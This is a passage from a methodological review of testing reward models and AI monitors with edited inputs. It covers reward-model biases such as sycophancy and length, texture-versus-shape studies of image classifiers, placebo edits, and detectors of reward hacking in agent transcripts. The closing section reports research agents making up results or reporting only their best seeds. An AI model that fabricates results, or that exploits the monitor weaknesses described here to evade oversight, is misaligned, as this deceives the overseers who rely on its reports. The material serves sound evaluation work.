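The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, the vaguer one in about 61% and the longer one in 60.1%. People preferred structure about as often, but chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose the sycophantic version about as often as people did.

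Across all five attributes, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, the figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the reward models and people had chosen independently on the jargon pairs, at the rates above, they would have disagreed on

$$0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209 = 48.5\%$$

of them. The reward models' choices were therefore no guide to which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

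The human labels are weak for some attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale from 67%, where every vote was two to one, to 100%, where every vote was unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two versions would average 75%, or about 71% if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so some of the conflict between models and people on these attributes is probably noise in the votes. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the voters for that attribute were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

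Some pairs also differ in more than the named attribute. In the paper's example pair for vagueness, the vague answer has items with headings such as "Data Utilization", while the specific answer is continuous prose. Since the reward models strongly prefer structure, part of their preference for vagueness may be a preference for headings. Double rewriting doesn't remove this error if the rewrites add or remove headings along with vagueness.

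### The link to training data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the presence of the exaggerated attributes had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

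They conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in their training data. That is plausible, but they did not train a reward model on balanced data to see whether the preferences disappeared. The language model that developers start from could also contribute to these preferences, and results from newer reward models suggest that it does.

### Persistent and new biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and one older model based on DeBERTa. They found that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy persist.

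To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. A language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The researchers attribute this to developers' efforts to remove the preference for long answers.

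The overconfidence test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had this hedge. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

The sycophancy test gave each reward model only questions it could answer correctly by itself. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Three of the models shared a training pipeline but started from different language models, and their rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. The training data alone therefore can't explain the bias, although the three also differ in size.

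The study reports two biases as new in reward models. The first is a response to the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Moving it among the options changed the results by 2% to 28%. The second is a response to the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. This test used existing answers rather than edited pairs, so other qualities of those models' answers could explain the correlations.

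### Removing a bias from the model's internal state

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each text into a list of numbers, *h*, from which it computes the score. They averaged these numbers over texts with an attribute and over texts without it, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as the attribute's direction *p*. The correction subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

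$$h' = h - \alpha (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With *α* = 1 it removes that part completely. The corrections narrowed the length gap and reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, and they reduced position bias in three. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length or position correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. The researchers had set five points as the largest acceptable loss, which is lenient because only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

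Applying the correction at full strength isn't always best. In another test, each answer came with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured the correlation between the level the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did slightly better at half strength.

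The method failed on sycophancy. It could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

### When attributes move together

Correcting one attribute can change others because they are correlated in the answers that a reward model scores. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined 1,200 responses in an audit of Gemini models. Longer responses had higher sycophancy scores overall, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation was 0.55 for prompts in the Authority Pressure category but −0.16 for those in Egotistical Validation, because the most sycophantic responses there were short and effusive. The study did not control length, so it cannot show whether flattery takes more words or the judges gave answers higher sycophancy scores for being long.

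In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a negative relation in a different setting. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Neither study measured reward scores, but together they imply that a reward model that favours only length could encourage sycophancy with some prompts and discourage it with others, without responding to sycophancy itself.

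Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward model and a penalty for length. If *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, the reward was

$$R(X,Y) - \lambda \frac{n}{100}.$$

They compared λ = 8 with λ = 0, using four training runs for each:

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
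| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedges, which add words and which reward models already score lower. They did not test that explanation directly, and they used only one language model and one reward model. Still, pairs that differ only in length would not have revealed the change in confidence. They recommend using a corrected reward model to select answers or in a short training run, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

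### From a measured response to its effect in use

Reward models are often used to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested two length corrections this way, with 64 answers per prompt. One correction fits a curve of reward against length over all prompts and subtracts it. Across prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction did not reduce the correlation that affects selection.

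The other was the correction from Fein and colleagues, which raised the average accuracy of the selected answers on mathematics problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the older reward model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the four newer models changed by more than 0.2 percentage points. The edited answers had shown that newer models penalize padding, but this penalty therefore made almost no difference to their choices among ordinary answers. One likely reason is that the padded answers were almost three times as long as the originals, and ordinary answers to the same problem may seldom differ that much in length.

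### Retraining on edited pairs

Another way to check whether a response matters is to train it away and see whether the reward model improves on data that nobody edited. Adding edited examples to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the attribute and had GPT-4o exaggerate it in the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, with some ordinary pairs added for structure and jargon. The changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

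| Attribute | Preference for the exaggerated version | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure, the reward models already matched people's preferences, so training them against it could only reduce agreement. The intervals are probably wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs.

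These tests used the same editing model and much the same instructions as the new training pairs. The only test on other data was RewardBench, where retraining hardly changed average scores. The study therefore gives no evidence that retraining made the reward models better at judging ordinary answers.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* found gains on RewardBench with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. This teaches the reward model to ignore differences irrelevant to the question, without anyone having to list the spurious features in advance.

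With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% after ordinary training, 82.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 87.8% with Crome. Across six combinations of base model and training method, Crome beat RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points, with the largest gains in safety and reasoning. Crome was less accurate than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and on difficult chat in three.

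The paper also tested Crome on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench items in 23 ways that should not change the correct choice, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome had not trained on these changes, but with Gemma-2-9B it did better than the other methods on 21 of them. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% from the original items to the altered ones, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its advantage on the altered items was already present on the originals.

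Training on ties, which are pairs of equally good answers, has some theoretical support. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* finds that it reduces reliance on spurious features, and proves for a simple class of models that adding more data from the same source does not.

### What a gain after retraining proves

A rise in accuracy on unedited data after retraining shows that the edited pairs taught the reward model something useful. It doesn't confirm the original measurement, because the pairs also add training data and pass on the editing model's judgement of quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Crome's pairs. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome still reached 85.2% on RewardBench, against 80.6% for ordinary training, but Gemma was also much larger than the reward model, so its judgement may still have contributed. A useful control is to retrain a second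 copy on the same number of pairs from the same editor, with a different attribute changed. If both copies improve equally, the original attribute does not explain the gain.

A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs in which the answer with more jargon is worse and 100 in which it is better. Before retraining, a reward model gets 60 of the first group and 80 of the second right. Afterwards it gets 75 and 65 right. Its accuracy is 70% both times, even though its response to jargon has changed considerably. Testers should therefore report the two groups separately. A reward model can also lose points when it stops relying on a surface feature that predicts the benchmark's correct answers, a problem known as label leakage.

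In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, retraining text classifiers on human-edited examples stopped them from relying on a known shortcut. But *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* points out that such edits can fail to help because they cover only a few of the features that matter. A retrained model may rely on those and neglect others. For example, if an editor always makes answers less accurate by changing names and dates, a reward model can learn to check names and dates and still miss a faulty inference.

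Bharadwaj and colleagues reply that they target specific biases, so their edits need less variety. That defence covers only the five attributes they named. Crome doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it still depends on a language model's list of the qualities that matter.

### Exaggeration and dose-response tests

An edited pair usually compares two extremes. In the jargon test, GPT-4o first added advanced terminology and then replaced specialised terms with everyday words. In one example, a sentence about blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Few ordinary answers read like that, so a reward model's response to such text may be weak evidence of how it responds to a few technical terms.

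The human judgements are consistent with this. In the training data, people preferred the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time, but they chose the exaggerated version in only 20.9% of the edited pairs. The questions and the people were different, and the training answers also differed in ways other than jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating an attribute makes it more noticeable. If so, the conflict between reward models and people could be much smaller at ordinary levels of jargon.

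A dose-response test measures the score at several levels of an attribute. Suppose a tester writes five versions of each base text and gets these results:

| Technical terms per 100 words | Share of ordinary answers at this level | Mean change in score from zero terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | +0.30 |
| 4 | 20% | +0.40 |
| 8 | 9% | +0.10 |
| 16 | 1% | −0.60 |

More jargon raises the reward model's score up to four terms, and 90% of ordinary answers have four or fewer. Comparing only the versions with 0 and 16 terms would miss this and suggest that the reward model dislikes jargon. People should rate the same versions. If their ratings peak at two terms and the reward model's scores peak at four, the reward model favours slightly too much jargon.

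The tester should rewrite every version directly from the same base text, because repeatedly intensifying one version lets other changes build up. The version with zero terms needs rewriting too, so that all five have been through the editor. It is better to ask for a specific number of terms and count them with a program, because an instruction such as "slightly more technical" is too loose. The program should also check whether length or formatting changes with the number of terms, since the curve would then mix their effects with that of jargon. Measuring the effect of two terms takes about four times as many base texts as measuring the effect of 16 with the same relative precision, because the effect in the table is half as large, assuming the differences are equally noisy.

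Plotting the scores of existing answers is not a substitute for controlled variation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against the length of existing answers to mathematics problems. The longer answers may belong to harder problems or contain more steps, so the plot can't be read as a dose-response curve for length.

The range to test depends on how developers use the reward model. If they use it only to choose among ordinary answers, testing the range found in those answers is enough. Training pushes answers towards whatever scores highest, so a reward model used in training also needs testing at extreme doses. With the scores in the table, training would tend to settle near four jargon terms per 100 words. If the score kept rising up to 16 terms, training could produce answers with far more jargon than almost any in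 the original sample.

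## Checking whether the model reacts to the alteration itself

An edit can make a text unlike anything a monitor processed in training. If the monitor's score then changes, the cause may be the edited attribute or the oddness of the text. The best-studied case of this problem comes from computer vision, where an experiment with artificial images led researchers to conclude that image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture. Researchers using other artificial images have since disputed that conclusion.

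### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect small local patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. Most learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) asked whether such a network recognises a cat by its outline or its fur.

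The first tests used images that kept an object's shape but removed its texture. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider on drawings that showed only edges. But the networks hadn't been trained on silhouettes or drawings, so they could have done poorly because these kinds of images were unfamiliar.

They therefore made more natural-looking images in which the two cues conflict. They took 160 pictures of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, from the same 16 categories. All four networks in the study classified every picture correctly. They then used a style-transfer program, which redraws one picture with the surface of another, to combine the pictures into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

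Let *n*<sub>s</sub> be the number of answers that match the shape and *n*<sub>t</sub> the number that match the texture. The shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

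They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape bias rose to 81%. The training and test images came from different style-transfer programs, so the network could not have done well just by adapting to one program's quirks. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60%, compared with 76% after normal training. Training on both kinds of image, and then on ordinary ones alone, brought accuracy to just under 77%.

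### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found three faults in this experiment. The texture pictures also contained colours and small shapes. The "bottle" texture, for example, was a picture of many bottles, so a network could have answered "bottle" from the bottles' outlines. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

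They also object to making the cues compete. A network may follow whichever cue is more prominent in a conflict image, even if it depends more on the other cue in ordinary photographs. They therefore suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs. Cutting a photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts global shape, the overall outline. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contour of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture, and converting to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

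These are the shares of their original accuracy that people and three of the networks kept:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

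Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two ResNet-50 rows support part of this, since the same architecture with better training kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape.

The comparison between texture and local shape is weaker, because the edits removed different amounts. By the study's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network would probably lose more than 20% of its accuracy if a filter removed four-fifths of the texture. The smoothing filter also removed about a fifth of the shape, so some of the loss under "texture suppressed" may not be due to texture. Texture and shape have no common scale, but plotting accuracy against the strength of each edit, as the study does for several datasets, is safer than comparing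 single settings.

Shuffling also creates straight seams where the squares meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the networks. One could estimate this effect by leaving the squares in place and drawing similar seams between them. Burgert and colleagues also note that some modern training methods blank out or move parts of images, so the better-trained networks may already have been accustomed to this kind of damage.

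### Cues that people cannot recognise

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, checked whether people could recognise the shape and the texture in the original cue-conflict images. They measured agreement between people with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. Many of the images therefore did not combine a clear shape with a clear texture.

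The result also depends on which answers count. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for an image with the shape of a cat. If the tester considers only "cat" and "dog", the network gets credit for recognising the cat, even though its first choice was "rabbit". CNNs named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21% when all labels counted, compared with 20% and 30% when the labels were restricted. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set.

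A ratio also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. As Kim and colleagues point out, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The ratio can rise while recognition gets worse. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of ResNets' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell but the shape bias on conflict images rose. In their own test, the response to both cues fell.

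That test, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories, 10 chosen for their distinctive shapes and 10 for their textures. People agreed much more on what these images showed (kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture). A network scores 1/*r* when it ranks the correct label in place *r*, so second place scores 0.5. Kim and colleagues average these scores separately for shape and texture and report them alongside the ratio. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original conflict images and 0.49, close to no preference, on the new ones.

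This agrees with Burgert and colleagues, but 0.49 does not measure ResNet-50's behaviour in general, because the shape and texture scores come from different categories and choosing easier textures would raise the texture score. Kim and colleagues also argue that their test is valid partly because it gives the results they expected, such as a stronger shape preference after training designed to produce it. This is weak support because the dispute is about which expectations are right.

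### A defence of texture bias with simpler images

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, ICML 2026) defends the original conclusion. Kayyam accepts that the conflict images spread texture into the background, but argues that suppression never removes a cue completely. To compare the two methods under the same conditions, he trained small networks from scratch to tell squares from circles in 28 × 28 pixel images. In training, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so either cue was enough to solve the task.

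All the networks were almost perfect on new images of the same kind. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks' answers followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the suppression test gave the same result. In the texture-only images, stripes or dots covered the whole picture so that no shape showed. Those images therefore had more texture than the training images, which may have made them easier.

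The experiment shows which cue these networks learn when both are equally reliable, but not which cue an ImageNet network uses in photographs, where one may be more informative. Kayyam distinguishes the two questions. His explanation for the bias is also open to doubt. He attributes it to CNN architecture, but a network without convolution also did better with texture alone, and retraining changed ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal in the studies by Geirhos and Burgert and their colleagues. Kayyam replies that such retraining leaves the underlying mechanism intact and that the bias returns when the data change.

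The dispute is partly about definitions. In *Position*, the paper behind the talk, Kayyam argues that most evidence of shape bias comes from local fragments of an outline and does not show that a network uses the shape of the whole object. Burgert and colleagues count such fragments as shape. Both sides can accept that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on small parts of an image and much less on their arrangement.

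The three approaches also measure different things. Conflict images show which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, suppression shows how much its accuracy depends on a cue, and single-cue images show whether it can recognise that cue by itself. A network could recognise shapes well and still follow texture whenever the two conflict. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports results for conflict images, shape-only accuracy and shuffled patches side by side, though it still restricts the answers to 16 classes.

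### Deleting features and retraining

An older debate concerned methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a network's answer. A simple check deletes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that accuracy might fall because the deletion removed information or because the altered image no longer resembled the training data. Their solution, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), also deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new network on the altered images. If the ranking is good, this network should be less accurate than one trained on images with the same number of pixels deleted at random.

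Retraining makes the damaged images familiar, but the test then measures a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) stresses that findings from the new network might not hold for the original. Also, if two features carry the same information and the tester deletes only one, the new network can learn to use the other and maintain accuracy, even if the original network depended on the deleted feature.

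The deletion can also reveal the answer, since blacking out all the pixels of an elephant leaves an elephant-shaped hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a remedy called Remove and Debias, which fills the hole with noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that this variant remains sensitive to generic processing of the importance map. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that pixels ranked as counting against the correct answer also reveal it, because they overlap the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still rates retraining among the more defensible tests, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

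Retraining a monitor on the edited transcripts shows whether they still contain enough information to identify a hack, but not whether the monitor already in use relies on the deleted part. Deleting the lines that tamper with a test can also leave a gap, and a retrained monitor could learn to treat gaps as signs of a hack. Replacing the lines with ordinary code, and making similar replacements in honest transcripts, would make the edits less informative.

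### Adding, removing and opposing an attribute in text

Testers of text monitors can combine the approaches from the image studies. For the hack detector from the factorial example, three comparisons of mean scores test the response to the hack:

| Test | Comparison | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Add the hack | Plain honest transcript, then the same with a hack | 10 → 80 |
| Remove the hack | Hack with alarming words, then the same without the hack | 85 → 40 |
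| Oppose the two attributes | Hack in plain wording against honest work with alarming words | 80 against 40 |

The detector gives the hack a higher score in the third comparison, so the hack affects the score more than the alarming words do when the two conflict. But if the alarm threshold is 35, the detector will typically also flag honest transcripts with alarming words. The tester would not discover this by checking only which transcript scored higher.

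When the attributes conflict, they should be about equally prominent. A transcript with one altered line of test code and 50 alarming words would have the same fault as the images whose texture filled the background. Hacks and words have no common scale, so the tester can vary the amount of each and report where the detector switches from responding to one to responding to the other.

People should then confirm that the attributes are recognisable, ideally by viewing one text at a time and answering a question about one attribute, as Kim and colleagues did with shape and texture. If reviewers can't agree on whether an edited answer sounds confident, a lie detector's failure to respond to confidence in that answer means little. People don't need to recognise a hack that a program can confirm, because a detector should find a real hack even if people overlook it.

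Results should include the absolute response as well as the preference. Suppose one detector flags 80 of 100 plainly worded hacks and 20 of 100 honest transcripts with alarming words, and another flags 8 of the hacks and 2 of the honest transcripts. For both detectors, 80% of the flagged transcripts are hacks, but the second misses 92 of the 100 hacks.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) shows how the two kinds of figure can diverge. Five small open models judged pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases with the same content. In one test, one summary was padded with redundant text. When the prompt told the judges to consider a list of criteria, 90% to 97% of the shift in verdicts went towards the padded summary, but the shift was only 9 to 14 percentage points. This is a moderate bias, though the first pair of figures alone would suggest that length almost entirely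 governed the verdicts.

Tapwal and colleagues also attached labels to the summaries, such as whether a language model or an older program had written them. With a plain prompt, all of the shift in verdicts followed the labels in one arrangement, but almost none of it did when they swapped the labels. Judges that relied on the content of the labels should have followed the swapped ones too, so the judges may have been responding partly to the presence of labels, regardless of their content. The study reports no confidence intervals, so small differences between its judges could be noise.

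### Placebo edits

A placebo edit changes about as much text as the real edit, in a similar place and preferably with the same editor, but leaves the attribute unchanged. It is used to separate the effect of changing the attribute from the effect of editing the text, just as an inactive pill in a drug trial is used to separate the drug's effect from the effect of being treated.

Suppose inserting 12 lines containing a hack into a set of transcripts raises the detector's score by 30 points on average, and inserting 12 lines of ordinary code into the same transcripts raises it by 9. About 21 points of the increase are then specific to the hack. If the ordinary code raised the score by 28 points, the detector would be responding mostly to the insertion itself.

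Paraphrases served as placebos when Yang and colleagues tested the effect of changing patients' gender in medical questions. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it changes the wording along with the attribute. Let *x* be the original text, *x*′ the text with the attribute changed and *x*″ the placebo version. If *d* measures how far the model's output moves, the quantity to test is

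$$\Delta = d(x, x') - d(x, x'').$$

A mean above zero indicates that the real edit moves the output more than the placebo does. This formula ignores the direction of each change, so the tester should also report the average change in score, where random reactions to wording tend to cancel out.

The choice of *d* affects what the test can find. Counting changed verdicts misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, because the verdict stays the same. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures that compared each text's probabilities detected moderate effects that counts of changed verdicts nearly always missed. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, but a monitor that outputs a graded score avoids the problem.

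Repeating the unedited prompt is not a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues compared 24 combinations of edit, question and model with the random variation between repeated runs. In 14 of them, the edit had a larger effect than that variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing. They found a similar result when they ran a published test of discrimination in important decisions, such as those about loans or jobs. Changing the person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.00 in the models they tested, yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts differed significantly from paraphrasing. The original study used a different model, so its finding could still be correct.

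A placebo comparison could also be so strict that it hides real effects. To check this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male, a question whose answer should change. The answer changed in 87% of cases with a small Llama model and 96% with a larger one, far more than after paraphrasing. They also added one year to the patient's age, which should not matter. With the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline. Someone testing a hack detector can run the same two checks with a blatant hack and a renamed variable.

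The size of the placebo edit matters too, because models react more to larger edits. *ACE-Align* (2026) tested whether a language model's simulated survey answers depend on the respondent's education. Changing the education level had a much larger effect than changing the respondent's ID or name initial. But changing an ID or an initial is a very small edit, so some of the gap may have come from the amount of text changed.

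Testers can make the comparison more demanding by including harmless changes that are known to affect monitors. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, the study of overclaiming in science, the researchers planned harmless "placebo" edits to length and formatting because earlier studies had found that both influence judges. Leaving these out would have made the judges look more stable than they were. The researchers also fixed the list of placebos before running any judge, so they could not choose the ones that gave the best result.

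### Planted spurious features

In another kind of test, researchers plant a spurious feature in the training data. In Waterbirds, a well-known example, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds mostly against land. A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify a waterbird in a forest. Researchers use such datasets to benchmark training methods meant to prevent shortcuts. They usually compare methods by worst-group accuracy, which in Waterbirds is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst.

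*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results across spurious correlation benchmarks and found that the benchmarks often disagree. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and overall the results on the two were negatively correlated. The correlation is stronger evidence of disagreement than the rank of any one method, because it covers all the methods and individual ranks are not very stable. In a later table in the paper, a different method comes first on Waterbirds.

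They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark. The first is ERM failure: a classifier trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training that minimises average error, should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise, there is no shortcut for a better method to prevent. The second is discriminative power, meaning that different methods should get different scores. The third is convergent validity, meaning that the benchmark should agree with others that test a similar problem and disagree with those that don't.

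To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious feature. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, such as waterbirds on land. They then calculate

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}.$$

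A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. *K* was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that the two differ because NICO++ is difficult for reasons other than the shortcut. Counting how often the feature and the label occur together would not show this. For example, colour may strongly predict a digit's label, but a model that receives only greyscale images cannot use it.

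These are the results for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Spread of accuracy across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations, and the last column shows how strongly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in *K* grows. ImageNetBG fails all three criteria and MultiNLI fails the third. The gap between passing and failing is sometimes small. ImageNetBG fails on discriminative power with a spread of 2.16 points, while another dataset passes with 2.96. The convergent validity of Waterbirds may be overstated, because the comparison included Citybirds, Bell and colleagues' own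 copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds.

The same criteria apply to monitors. Suppose a tester adds the comment "quick fix" to most of the training transcripts that contain hacks and to few of the honest ones, then compares ways of training a detector. An ordinary detector should miss many hacks that lack the comment. If it doesn't, it has not learned the planted shortcut, and a new training method's good score is not evidence that the method resists shortcuts. If every method gets nearly the same score, the test doesn't help the tester choose between them. If the ranking changes when the tester plants a different feature of similar difficulty, such as a file name, the ranking probably reflects the particular feature more than resistance to shortcuts.

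*BenchBrowser* (2026) tests the convergent validity of language model benchmarks by comparing how models rank on one set of questions with how they rank on others retrieved for the same skill. In some cases the order is reversed. One reason is that the same skill name can cover different tasks. Two puzzle-solving benchmarks, for example, may contain different kinds of puzzle.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend finding the valid benchmark with the closest *K* and using the method that does best on it. On five of the eight datasets they tried, this matched or beat both the method with the best average over all benchmarks and the method with the best average over the valid ones. Compared with averaging over all benchmarks, using the closest valid one raised worst-group accuracy by only about 0.35 points on average, and lowered it by 3.6 points on one dataset. Averaging over the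 valid benchmarks raised it by about 0.8 points on average, so discarding invalid benchmarks helped more than searching for the most similar one.

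## Comparing synthetic failures with natural ones

A synthetic failure is written, injected or elicited for a test, while a natural failure arises without anyone asking for or inserting it. A placebo edit can show that a monitor responds to an inserted hack and not just to the fact that the text was edited, but the inserted hack may still differ from the hacks that agents commit unprompted.

Testers use synthetic failures because natural ones are scarce. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. When the instructions prohibited reward hacking, the agents rarely hacked, and they did so in only a few ways, such as making up results or reporting only the best random seeds.

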